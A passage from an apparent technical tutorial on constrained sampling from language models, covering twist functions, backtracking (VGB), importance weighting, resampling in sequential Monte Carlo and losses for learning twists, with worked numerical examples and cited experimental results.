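A twist can also reflect a token too late. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model generates random bits and each 1 multiplies φ by e, so the posterior contains 73% ones. The learned twist gives each prefix the value that would be correct for the prefix without its last bit. This value is always within a factor of two of the optimal twist, but it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1. The sampler therefore generates 50% ones, as if it had no twist, and the reverse KL grows by 0.12 with every bit.

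Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a completion s shows how such errors enter:

q(s) = [p(s) ψ(s) / N(start)] × product of ψ(h) / N(h) over the intermediate prefixes h of s

N(start) is the normalizer before the first token. The first part is the posterior if ψ(s) equals φ(s) and there are no intermediate errors. Each factor ψ(h)/N(h) is the ratio of a prefix's score to the average score one token later. If the twist satisfied the recursion from the previous section, all these factors would be 1.

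In the example with ψ(A) = 0.3, the sampler computes N(A) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 when it chooses the second word. The ratio ψ(A)/N(A) is 3, so the earlier score was three times too high. For B, ψ(B) and N(B) are both 0.6, so the ratio is 1. Greedy token reweighting uses N(h) to rescale the probabilities and then discards it. Weighting each text by N(h)/ψ(h) would change the ratio of A to B from 2:1 to 2:3, matching the posterior probabilities of 40% and 60%. Particle methods include this factor in their importance weights. A sampler that produces only one text cannot use it, because a text's weight matters only relative to the weights of others.

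Rohatgi and colleagues also show that if a twist obeys the recursion, its errors do not grow with length. Such a twist is optimal for a slightly different judge, so the sampler draws exactly from a slightly different posterior. A network trained to score prefixes separately may not obey the recursion.

### Comparison with weighted particles

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the discarded factors matter on practical tasks. In three of its tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a grammar mask translates descriptions of planning goals into a formal language, writes SQL queries, or generates drug-like molecules in a text notation. The scores below are accuracies for goals and queries, and a standard measure of drug-likeness for molecules. All methods used ten particles.

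| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Masking with weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Masking with weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | 0.596 |
| Masking with an extra check | 0.289 | 0.392 | 0.581 |
| Weights, resampling and extra check | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

The difference between the first and last rows comes partly from correcting the mask and partly from the full method's use of a check that the grammar cannot express, such as simulating a plan to see whether it reaches the stated goal. Weights alone, which use no extra information about the task, improved the scores for molecules and queries by about 0.04 and made no significant difference for planning goals. Resampling copies partial texts with high weights and drops others during generation. With the grammar alone, it raised accuracy on planning goals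 to 0.401.

Loula and colleagues call the gains from the weights modest, and suggest that masking may cause less distortion in these tasks than in ordinary prose. They also estimated how closely each method matched the posterior, using 100 runs on one representative problem per task. Sampling from the locally constrained model without weights was significantly less accurate in every task, including a fourth on Python code. One problem per task is little evidence for the size of the difference, but its direction agrees with the theory.

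### Correcting errors by backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues correct the errors while working on only one text at a time. Their method, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. From a prefix h, it adds a token x with weight p(x | h) ψ(hx) or deletes the last token with weight ψ(h). It normalizes these weights into probabilities. The sampler also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that it settles into a stable distribution.

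With ψ(A) = 0.3, the sampler still moves from the start to A two thirds of the time. At A, the weight is 0.1 for continuing to "A good" and 0.3 for going back, so when the sampler moves, it goes back three times out of four. At B, both weights are 0.6, so it goes back half the time. Overestimating ψ(A) sends the sampler to A too often, but also makes it more likely to go back from there.

In the long run, the sampler moves from h to hx as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to p(hx)ψ(hx). A finished text s connects only to the prefix one token shorter, so the sampler visits it in proportion to p(s)φ(s), provided the last score is the judge's own. Errors in the intermediate scores affect only how quickly the sampler reaches these proportions. In the example, "A good" accounts for 40% of visits to finished texts.

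If every intermediate twist is within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimal one, the number of steps needed grows roughly as T²(1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. The sampler may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating the run until it stops at a finished one raises the number of steps to about T³. A modified version reduces this to T². Ordinary token reweighting takes T steps. Rejection sampling does not depend on a twist, but the number of steps it needs can grow exponentially with T.

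The guarantee is weaker if the twists are accurate only on average over the posterior. VGB then gives most posterior texts a probability not too far below the correct one, but it may also produce other texts too often.

The experiments used a shortcut that stops at the first finished text. In the two-word example, each trip from the start finishes through A with probability 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and through B with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so half the texts start with A. This is closer to the posterior than the 67% without backtracking, but not exact. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the samples.

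Even with this shortcut, VGB was often closer to the posterior than token reweighting. On the task with the letters a, b and c, the twist was trained on sampled completions instead of having an error built in. VGB had a lower KL divergence, and its advantage increased with length. In another experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function. Each of 20 repetitions compared 1,000 passing outputs per method. The average error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for token reweighting. For the types of objects in the tests, the difference between the methods was within the statistical uncertainty. About 37% of the outputs were distinct for both methods.

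Backtracking can improve masking without a trained predictor. Rohatgi and colleagues had the same model write 32 tokens without the letter "e". They multiplied the mask by a constant for each remaining token, and the choice of constant controlled how often VGB backtracked. For a broad range of constants, another language model judged the resulting sentences more coherent than those from ordinary masking. The improvements in their experiments mostly required more computation.

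*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to models that generate continuous data by gradually removing noise. In tests with an exact final score, backtracking stayed about as accurate as errors in the intermediate scores increased, but it took longer. When the errors were large, guidance without backtracking and a particle method with a limited number of particles both kept producing samples in the wrong proportions.

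### When token reweighting is enough

Token reweighting takes much less compute than these corrections because it generates one text and needs only the base model and a predictor. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone and 0.095 with GeDi. A predictor can sometimes work with several base models, even though the optimal twist depends on the base model. Mudgal and colleagues used their predictors with other PaLM 2 models without retraining and still matched the results of choosing the best of K complete replies.

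How accurate the twist values must be depends on how likely the verdict is. Nie and colleagues prove that if no twist value is off by more than δ, the total variation error at one step is at most δ/(m − δ), where m is defined as before. For δ = 0.01, the error is at most about 2% when m is 0.5. When m is 0.02, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation error can't exceed 1. A predictor accurate enough for a common property may therefore be too inaccurate for a rare one.

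Requiring several properties at once also makes the task harder. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that combined FUDGE with fine-tuning to make a language tutor use particular grammatical constructions. That approach's accuracy was 87% for one construction and 50% for six. The paper's own particle method improved on these results, but it checked for the constructions with programs instead of a learned predictor, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of particles.

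Token reweighting worked well for Özgü and colleagues, whose predictor, SHIM, estimates the chance of a valid completion from the candidate token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks the position in the grammar. They trained it on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar and multiplied the masked probabilities by its estimates, much as FUDGE does. Averaged across grammars for logical expressions and SQL queries, the KL divergence from the posterior was four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. A method that repeatedly samples and adjusts the probabilities took up to 20 times as long as masking. The parser helps SHIM because its state already summarizes much of what determines whether a text can still become valid. A predictor for tone or truthfulness would have to learn such a summary from the text itself.

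## Particles, weights and resampling

Greedy token reweighting discards the information in its normalizer N(h). Twisted sequential Monte Carlo stores this information as a weight for each of its K texts and uses the weights to choose among them. In the simplest version, the sampler uses the weights only after all K texts are finished.

### Weighting whole completions

Importance sampling draws K completions from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that we can sample from and whose probabilities we can compute. Each completion s receives the importance weight

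w(s) = p(s)φ(s) / q(s)

A completion's weight is zero if it fails, and large if it passes but the proposal produces it too rarely. To return one text, the sampler picks one of the K candidates with probability proportional to its weight. The average of the K weights, Ẑ, estimates Z.

Suppose the proposal is the twisted model with ψ(A) = 0.3 instead of the correct 0.1, and with the correct ψ(B) = 0.6. It generates "A good" two thirds of the time and "B good" one third of the time. The weight of "A good" is 0.08 / (2/3) = 0.12, and the weight of "B good" is 0.12 / (1/3) = 0.36. The expected weight is 2/3 × 0.12 + 1/3 × 0.36 = 0.20, which equals Z.

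With one particle there is nothing to choose from, so the returned text starts with A 66.7% of the time. With two particles, there are three cases:

| First words of the two candidates | Probability | Ẑ | Chance of returning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 4/9 | 0.12 | 1 |
| One of each | 4/9 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Both B | 1/9 | 0.36 | 0 |

Averaged over the cases, Ẑ is still 0.20, and the chance of returning A is 0.556. This chance falls to 0.479 with 4 particles, 0.430 with 10 and 0.403 with 100, approaching A's posterior probability of 0.4.

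The estimate of Z is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any positive twist and any K, including K = 1. However, unless the twists are perfect, the returned text follows the posterior exactly only in the limit of many particles. McCurdy and colleagues call the resulting approximation of the posterior consistent but biased.

The difference arises because Ẑ is a plain average, while the chance of returning A is the weight of the A candidates divided by the weight of all candidates. The numerator and denominator are each correct on average, but their ratio is not. In the table, the runs with too many A's also have a low Ẑ, yet they count as much as the others. If we multiply each run's chance of returning A by its Ẑ, the average is 4/9 × 0.12 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.08. Dividing by Z gives the correct 0.4.

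Golowich and colleagues use this fact to correct the returned sample. They accept a run with probability proportional to its Ẑ and otherwise start over. In the example the largest possible Ẑ is 0.36, so the sampler can accept with probability Ẑ/0.36. The returned text then starts with A exactly 40% of the time, even with one particle, and the sampler needs 1.8 runs on average. On real text the largest possible Ẑ is unknown, so they choose the divisor using a bound on the ratio between the learned and optimal twists, and cap the acceptance probability at 1. The cap leaves some error, but they prove that this error shrinks exponentially as K grows, provided the bound holds for every prefix.

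Without such a correction, the error shrinks more slowly. According to the tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), the reverse KL between the returned sample's distribution and the target is at most C/K, where the constant C depends on the problem.

All of this assumes that the sampler picks the returned text at random according to the weights. McCurdy and colleagues instead return the particle with the highest weight. In the example, that rule would return A only when every particle starts with A, which happens with probability 1.7% for K = 10. The rule suits their purpose of producing one good sentence, but adding particles would move the distribution of the returned text further from the posterior.

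### Weights for each token

To compare texts before they are finished, we split the weight into one factor per token. When the sampler extends a prefix h with a token x drawn from q(x | h), it multiplies the particle's weight by

[p(x | h) / q(x | h)] × [ψ(hx) / ψ(h)]

This factor is the incremental weight. We set ψ to 1 before the first token and replace ψ(hx) with the judge's φ(s) at the last token. When we multiply the factors, the intermediate twists cancel, so the product is again p(s)φ(s)/q(s).

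If the base model is the proposal, the first ratio is 1 and the incremental weight is ψ(hx)/ψ(h). A particle's weight rises or falls as its latest token makes a pass look more or less likely. In the example, the first word gives a weight of 0.3 to A and 0.6 to B. A good second word multiplies these by 1/0.3 and 1/0.6, so both passing completions end with a weight of 1. The twist has no effect on the result if the sampler uses only the final weights.

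If the twisted model is the proposal, q(x | h) is p(x | h)ψ(hx)/N(h). Substituting this into the formula gives

[p(x | h) N(h) / (p(x | h) ψ(hx))] × [ψ(hx) / ψ(h)] = N(h) / ψ(h)

The weight depends only on the prefix before the drawn token x, because the proposal already accounts for the twist of x. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for given twists, this proposal minimizes the variance of the incremental weight. In the example, the first factor is N(start) = 0.36 for every particle. The second is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 after A and 0.6/0.6 = 1 after B, so the final weights are 0.12 and 0.36.

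The last token can be an exception. Using φ in the proposal at that point would require the judge's verdict on every possible last token, which is expensive if the judge is a separate neural network. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a learned approximation ψ(s) for the last draw and correct for it afterward. The last incremental weight is then

[N(h) / ψ(h)] × [φ(s) / ψ(s)]

and the second factor does depend on the token drawn. If the approximation scored passing completions at 1 and failing ones at 0.05, the proposal would write "bad" after A in 0.045/0.145, or 31%, of cases. Since φ is 0 for these texts, their weight becomes 0 and the sampler never returns them while any other particle has passed.

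With the optimal twist, N(h) equals ψ*(h), so every factor after the first is 1 and all particles have the same weight, Z. A single particle then gives the exact value of Z and an exact sample. Zhao and colleagues show that this requires the intermediate targets to match the posterior's distributions over prefixes and the proposal to match the posterior's next-token probabilities.

### Copying and dropping particles

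Resampling uses the weights while the texts are still growing. The full algorithm repeats three steps for each token, then makes a final draw:

1. Extend every particle with a token from the proposal.
2. Multiply its weight by the incremental weight.
3. Draw K new particles from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, then give each of them the old set's average weight.
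4. After the last token, skip step 3 and return one completion, drawn with probability proportional to weight.

A high-weight particle usually receives several copies, which then continue separately, while a low-weight particle may receive none. Giving all copies the average weight keeps the total weight unchanged, so the average of the final weights still estimates Z. Zhao and colleagues write the same estimate as a product, over all steps, of the average incremental weight.

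Resampling makes the twist useful even when the base model is the proposal. With many particles, 80% start with A after the first draw. Resampling with the weights 0.3 and 0.6 reduces this to 67% and raises the share of particles that end with a good word from 20% to 27%. With the optimal twist, resampling would bring both shares to 40%. In both cases, particles starting with A end up with 40% of the total weight, because the last weight factor divides by the twist used in resampling.

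The benefit of resampling grows with sequence length. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* compares ten particles with and without resampling on a test problem, measuring the average log-probability per step that the target assigns to the samples. As the number of steps rises from 10 to 40, this average falls from −2.76 to −9.86 without resampling, but only from −2.47 to −2.77 with it.

Resampling also adds randomness. Suppose four particles have 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the total weight. If the sampler makes four independent draws, the best particle receives no copies 6% of the time. Systematic resampling avoids this. It lays the four shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and places four evenly spaced points on the line, shifted together by one random amount. The best particle always receives exactly two copies and the second receives one. The last copy goes to the third particle with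 probability 60% and to the fourth with probability 40%. Stratified resampling instead chooses a separate random point within each quarter of the line. According to the tutorial, systematic resampling is often slightly more accurate, but it can fail to converge for some orderings of the particles.

Texts sampled from a language model end at different lengths. The algorithm in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) stops extending a particle once its text reaches the end marker. The finished particle keeps its weight and can still be copied during resampling while the others continue.

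### Effective sample size

If the weights are nearly equal, resampling adds randomness and loses some of the distinct texts for little gain. Many samplers therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of particles, K, when all weights are equal, and 1 when one particle has all the weight. For two particles with weights 0.12 and 0.36, it is 0.48² / (0.12² + 0.36²) = 1.6. For many particles from the same proposal, it is about 76% of K.

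In adaptive resampling, the sampler skips the resampling in step 3 unless the effective sample size falls below a threshold, commonly K/2. Until then, it carries each particle's weight forward and keeps multiplying it by the new weight at each step. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of trigger in a sampler that guides models on mathematics and programming problems and extends particles by blocks of tokens instead of single tokens.

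The estimate of Z remains unbiased under adaptive resampling, even though the decision to resample depends on the particles. *Graphical model inference* (2019) gives a short argument for this. Skipping a resampling step has the same effect as systematic resampling with equal probabilities, which copies each particle exactly once. An adaptive sampler can therefore be treated as one that always resamples, sometimes with equal probabilities, so the usual proof of unbiasedness applies.

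A small effective sample size indicates that a few particles carry most of the weight. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) warns that a poorly chosen twist can quickly cause this. A large effective sample size, however, does not show that the particles represent the posterior, because it is calculated only from the weights of the particles the sampler has.

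Suppose the twist badly underestimates A, with ψ(A) = 0.001, and the twisted model is the proposal. The proposal then starts with A only 0.7% of the time. With ten particles, 94% of runs contain no A. In those runs every weight is 0.12 and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum, although the sampler has missed 40% of the posterior.

An unbiased Ẑ can still be inaccurate in every run, as the same example shows. Ẑ is 0.12 in 94% of runs and at least 1.3 in the others, because "A good" has a weight of about 12. These values average to exactly 0.20, but no run gives an estimate near that, and the returned text starts with A only about 6% of the time.

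The logarithm of Ẑ is on average lower than log Z, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Zhao and colleagues use this to construct a lower bound on log Z.

### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased

Without resampling, the proposal draws each completion s with probability q(s) and gives it the weight p(s)φ(s)/q(s), so the expected weight is the sum of q(s) × p(s)φ(s)/q(s). The q(s) cancels, leaving the sum of p(s)φ(s), which is Z. This requires only that the proposal give some probability to every completion that can pass. If the proposal is limited to the 200 most likely next tokens, as in FUDGE, the estimate leaves out passing completions that need any other token.

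Resampling does not change this, because a particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. A particle with twice the average weight is replaced by two copies on average, each with the average weight, so its expected contribution to the total stays the same.

We can check this for K = 2 with the base model as the proposal, ψ(A) = 0.3, ψ(B) = 0.6, and resampling after the first word:

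| First words drawn | Probability | Average weight after the first word | Expected Ẑ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Both B | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, each new particle is A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and has a weight of 0.45. The second word multiplies this weight by an average of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 after A and 0.6/0.6 = 1 after B. The expected final weight is therefore 0.45 × (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1) = 0.35.

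Each value in the last column is the average of the optimal twists, 0.1 and 0.6, for the words drawn. The incorrect 0.3 influenced which particles the sampler copied, but later dividing by the same number canceled its effect on average. Weighting the three rows by their probabilities gives 0.064 + 0.112 + 0.024 = 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues prove the general result by treating an entire run, with all its tokens and resampling choices, as a single draw from a larger space. They define a target on this space in which one of the K texts comes from the posterior and the sampler generates the rest as usual. Dividing the target's unnormalized probability of a run by the sampler's probability of it gives Ẑ, so Ẑ is an ordinary importance weight for the whole run and the one-line calculation applies again.

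### Choosing the proposal

Any proposal that can produce every passing completion gives the right answer as the number of particles grows, but the number needed can differ enormously between proposals. The base model is the simplest choice because only the tokens actually drawn need twist values, but promising tokens must be drawn by chance before resampling can copy the particles that contain them. The twisted model makes promising tokens more likely to be drawn, but it needs a twist value for every possible next token.

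Golowich and colleagues prove that the choice of proposal matters even when the twist is perfect. A sampler that draws from the twisted model then needs only one particle, but with the base model as the proposal, the particle method in some cases needs at least on the order of √T particles for a useful approximation.

With perfect twists, their upper bound on the total variation distance between the returned sample's distribution and the posterior is T√(C/K), where C is the largest factor by which the posterior raises the base model's probability of any next token. In the two-word example, C is 10 because the posterior raises the probability of "good" after A from 0.1 to 1. The bound then guarantees a distance below 0.1 only for K above 4,000. The example needs far fewer particles, so the bound is more useful for identifying hard cases than for choosing K. A proposal closer to the posterior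 reduces C, which has a minimum of 1.

To test this, Golowich and colleagues defined the base model with one prompt and the target with another. The optimal twist is then the ratio of a prefix's probabilities under the two prompts, so they could compute it exactly. Even with this twist, the sampling error varied from case to case. It correlated strongly with how much the target changed the next-token probabilities, which they measured with a KL divergence.

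Golowich and colleagues also propose a sampler that gets some of the twisted model's advantage using only draws from the base model. It picks a random particle h, extends it with a token x from the base model and keeps the result with probability ψ(hx) / (ηψ(h)), where the constant η keeps this value from exceeding 1. It repeats this until it has K extended particles. The tokens it keeps after a given prefix follow the twisted model. Averaged over x, the probability of keeping an extension of h is N(h) / (ηψ(h)), which is proportional to the incremental weight. The rejections therefore replace both the better proposal and the resampling. With a perfect twist, one particle is again enough.

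When the outcome is not rare, the base model can be an adequate proposal. McCurdy and colleagues use it in all their experiments and replace learned twists with simple hand-written programs. To elicit "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", for example, they use a quick text search to reward partial sentences that contain "enjoy", then check the finished sentence with a full grammatical analysis. The method raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58% to 98%.

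Golowich and colleagues compared resampling during generation with best-of-K on the Math500 benchmark. Best-of-K draws K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods used 32 answers from the base model, and the researchers ran each method 100 times per problem. Resampling was more accurate on most problems, but this does not by itself mean its samples were closer to the posterior.

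### An experiment on a rare outcome

Zhao and colleagues compared the two proposals on a condition that the base model almost never meets. They had TinyStories, a small model trained on simple children's stories, write 10 tokens after a standard opening. A story passed if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one that passed.

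They trained a twist function for this condition and tested both proposals with and without resampling, which gave four samplers. They averaged 20 runs for each sampler and number of particles. They measured quality by how closely an upper and a lower bound on log Z agreed, since close agreement implies that the returned stories nearly follow the posterior.

| Proposal | Without resampling | With resampling |
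|---|---|---|
| Base model | Generally found no passing story | Nearly exact, but only with many particles |
| Twisted model | Nearly exact with few particles | About the same as without resampling |

We would expect the top left result at such a low Z. Without resampling, the twists cancel out of the base model's weights, so the sampler is equivalent to drawing K stories and choosing among those that pass. If none pass, every weight is 0. To avoid taking the logarithm of 0, Zhao and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to the judge's function, and the lower bound stayed near log 10⁻¹⁶, or about −36.

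Resampling made the base model usable as a proposal because it applied the twists before the stories were finished. It copied particles that had happened to draw a promising token, and generation continued from those copies. The twisted proposal achieved the same accuracy with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With this proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt, and resampling at every step gave results similar to resampling based on the effective sample size.

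Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the learned twist, which was most effective when it guided the choice of each token. Resampling used the same information less efficiently. It became redundant because the incremental weight under the twisted model, N(h)/ψ(h), measures only how far the twist violates its recursion. If the twist is accurate, this ratio is close to 1 for all particles, so there is little reason to prefer one over another.

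This result may not extend to longer texts. Errors can compound only a little over ten tokens, but over several hundred, small deviations of N(h)/ψ(h) from 1 could produce very uneven weights. Resampling also matters more when the proposal doesn't use information that the weights contain. In the planning task of Loula and colleagues, for example, the proposal was a grammar mask, and resampling greatly improved accuracy.

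Resampling also requires twist values to be comparable across different prefixes, whereas the proposal only compares extensions of the same prefix to choose the next token. If we multiplied the twists of all extensions of one prefix by ten, the next-token probabilities after that prefix would stay the same, but resampling would give these extensions ten times too many copies relative to the others. A function trained only to make good next-token choices can contain arbitrary factors of this kind.

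Zhao and colleagues observed this problem with functions they had trained only as proposals. Resampling with them could give worse estimates of Z than not resampling. Dividing each function by its normalizer N(h) at every step removes the arbitrary factors, but it also makes every incremental weight before the last equal to 1, so resampling has no effect. To be useful for resampling, a twist must be trained to score prefixes by how promising they are relative to one another.

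## Learning the twist functions

The exact chance of a pass is unknown for almost every prefix, so a twist network has to learn from finished completions and the judge's verdicts on them. Training methods differ in how they turn these verdicts into scores for prefixes and in which completions they need.

### The network

A language model computes a vector that summarizes the prefix h, and its last layer turns this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A twist can use the same vector through an added layer or small network, called a head, that produces a second list of scores. The score for token x is log ψ(hx), and using the logarithm keeps ψ positive. Adding these scores to the base model's log-probabilities and applying the softmax gives the twisted model, and the softmax's normalizing sum is N(h). One pass through the base model is therefore enough to compute the proposal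 and, with ψ(h) from the previous step, the incremental weight.

The twist can also be a separate network that processes the prefix itself. Such a network may capture information about the outcome that the base model's vector lacks, but it has to run at every token. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) describe a trade-off between the twist's expressiveness and the sampler's speed, so they use a small multilayer network.

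Either design can also take the desired outcome o as an input, which gives a twist ψ(h, o). In the infilling task described earlier, o is the passage that the text must lead into. For reviews, it could be a rating from one to five stars. Training on one outcome can improve the twists for others. Multiplying the twist by a factor that depends only on o doesn't affect sampling, because the sampler only compares prefixes under the same outcome.

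### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues propose a training method called contrastive twist learning (CTL). Let σ_t be the posterior's distribution over prefixes of length t. The twist defines its own distribution over the same prefixes, the intermediate target π_t(h) = p(h)ψ(h)/Z_t. CTL adds up the forward KL between the two at every length:

loss = sum over t of KL(σ_t‖π_t)

Forward KL is large when the target gives too little probability to prefixes of passing completions, so that resampling would wrongly drop them. Zhao and colleagues hope that matching each length separately will prevent this while the twist is only half-trained.

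To reduce the loss, we need its gradient ∇ with respect to the network's parameters. Written out, the term for length t is

KL(σ_t‖π_t) = average under σ_t of [log σ(h) − log p(h) − log ψ(h)] + log Z_t

Training changes only log ψ(h) and log Z_t. Since Z_t is the sum of p(h)ψ(h), and ∇ψ = ψ∇log ψ,

∇log Z_t = sum over h of [p(h)ψ(h)/Z_t] ∇log ψ(h) = average of ∇log ψ(h) under π_t

Each training step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

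(average of ∇log ψ(h) under σ_t) − (average of ∇log ψ(h) under π_t)

The σ_t average raises the twist on positive samples, which are prefixes of passing completions, while the π_t average lowers it on negative samples, which are prefixes that the current twist favors. The two averages cancel when π_t equals σ_t. Energy-based models, which learn an unnormalized probability for images or other data, have a gradient of the same form.

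In the two-word example, suppose training starts from ψ(A) = 0.3 and ψ(B) = 0.6 and can adjust the two values separately. The target π₁ gives A a share of 67%, but only 40% of passing completions start with A. The gradient is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 for log ψ(A) and +0.27 for log ψ(B). A step of size 1 changes the values to 0.23 and 0.78, which lowers A's share to 54%. After many small steps, the values settle near 0.17 and 1.04, where A's share is 40%.

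These final values have the correct ratio, six, but they are not probabilities of a pass, and one of them exceeds 1. CTL determines the values at each length only up to a common factor. Because it compares all prefixes of the same length with one another, it avoids the separate factor for each prefix that made functions trained only as proposals unsuitable for resampling.

### Positive and negative samples

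Drawing negative samples does not require the judge. The sampler draws prefixes from the base model or the twisted model, gives each prefix h the weight p(h)ψ(h)/q(h), and divides the weights by their sum. The weighted average over these prefixes approximates the average under π_t.

Positive samples must come from the posterior. Rejection sampling supplies exact ones, and truncating an accepted completion at any length gives an exact positive prefix of that length. This can be worthwhile even when rejection sampling is slow, because it is needed only during training, and the learned twist then speeds up all later sampling.

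If the twist takes the outcome as an input, we can get exact posterior samples without discarding any completions. We draw a completion from the base model, then draw an outcome, such as a star rating for a review, from the judge's probabilities for that completion. The completion is an exact posterior sample for that outcome. To train the infilling twist, Zhao and colleagues let the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as the required passage. The first 15 are then an exact sample of text leading into that passage. However, this method does not let us choose the outcome, so it produces few samples for rare outcomes.

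*Foresight* (2026) uses a related idea to study rare events in random processes. It starts simulations in the rare state, lets them relax toward ordinary states, and reverses the recorded paths so that they end in the rare state. A language model that writes from left to right cannot start from an outcome and work backward.

When passes are rare and no such shortcut exists, Zhao and colleagues use approximate positives. They run the sampler with its current twists and weight the finished completions by p(s)φ(s)/q(s), or by the equivalent particle weights if they resample. With ψ(A) = 0.3, the twisted model writes "A good" two thirds of the time, but the weights of 0.12 and 0.36 reduce its share to the correct 40% in a large batch. Samples drawn with an inaccurate twist can therefore be used to correct it. Training updates the twist using the difference between the positive weights, which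 contain the judge's function, and the negative weights, which contain the current twist.

Small batches are less reliable. With ψ(A) = 0.001, as in the previous section, 94% of batches of ten contain no text that starts with A. The positives and negatives in these batches all start with B, so their averages cancel and the twist does not change. Only the remaining 6% of batches can correct the error.

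### Other losses

Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, trains the twist to satisfy its recursion. For an unfinished prefix, the loss is

(log N(h) − log ψ(h))²

where N(h) is the average of the twists one token later. Training treats N(h) as a fixed number, so it adjusts the earlier twist to match the later ones. With ψ(A) = 0.3 and N(A) = 0.1, the loss is 1.21, and reducing it pulls ψ(A) toward 0.1. For a finished completion, the loss is (log φ(s) − log ψ(s))². The verdict enters only there and has to spread back through the text, one token at a time if each prefix has its own adjustable value.

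This loss can use prefixes from any source, including failed texts and texts from an old version of the sampler. But if the judge returns only 0 or 1, log φ is negative infinity for a failing completion. Replacing 0 with a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁶ gives a target of about −37, and the squared errors on failing texts can then exceed 1,000 and dominate training.

SIXO (smoothing inference with twisted objectives) trains the network to classify prefixes as coming from posterior samples or from the base model, using equal numbers of each. The network's logit, its output before conversion to a probability, serves as log ψ(h). For a perfect classifier, ψ(h) is σ(h)/p(h), which is 0.5 for A and 3 for B.

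*Foresight* trains a classifier of this kind and gives the conversion: the logit is the logarithm of the optimal twist minus the logarithm of Z, the event's overall probability. In the example, multiplying 0.5 and 3 by Z = 0.20 recovers the optimal twists, 0.1 and 0.6. If Z is known, the classifier alone can estimate the chance of the event from a given state, but poor calibration biases this estimate, and nothing indicates how large the error is. Using the classifier as a twist in a particle sampler removes both problems. *Foresight* also multiplies logits that are too close to zero by a factor of at least 1, which does not bias the sampler's estimate.

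FUDGE has the simplest loss. The base model completes each prefix, and the network learns by binary classification to predict the verdict on the completion, or the judge's probability when φ can take values between 0 and 1. The prediction that minimizes the expected loss is the average verdict, ψ*(h). One version of Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding uses the squared error (φ(s) − ψ(h))², which has the same minimizer.

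The completions for FUDGE have to come from the base model, or training has to correct for their source. Suppose they come from a twisted model that scores passing completions at 1 and failing ones at 0.05. This model writes "good" after A 69% of the time, so the network would learn 0.69 for A instead of 0.1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each prefix by the importance weight of the text it comes from. Here the weights p(s)/q(s) would restore 0.1, as long as the twisted model still produces some failing texts.

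*Estimating Great Expectations* uses these predictors to reduce the variance of probability estimates. To avoid bias, it applies them only to samples they weren't trained on. Twists need the same precaution, because Ẑ may be biased if it is computed from samples that were used to train the twist. In a test on the readability of 6.68 million stories from TinyStories-8M, a very small model, a simple logistic regression on features of the prefix lowered the variance by a median of 10%, and a predictor that used only the last step lowered it by 8%. The gains may be small partly because the existing estimator already steered its sampling toward each level of readability.

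The table summarizes what each loss needs and what it would learn in the two-word example.

| Loss | Completions needed | Result of perfect training | ψ(A), ψ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | Posterior samples and prefixes favored by the current twist | ψ* times a constant | 0.17, 1.04 |
| Soft Q-learning | Any, with verdicts | ψ* | 0.1, 0.6 |
| SIXO | Posterior samples and base model samples | ψ*/Z | 0.5, 3 |
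| FUDGE | Base model samples with verdicts | ψ* | 0.1, 0.6 |

All four rows would give the same exact sampler. The losses differ in how they behave when the network and the data are limited.

### The 2024 comparison

Zhao and colleagues compared the four losses on three tasks. In the first, TinyStories-33M continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and φ was a classifier's probability that the story is toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and φ was the probability of a one-star rating under a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The third was the infilling task, again with TinyStories-33M, with results averaged over 2,000 passages. Training used exact positives for infilling and approximate ones for the other two tasks.

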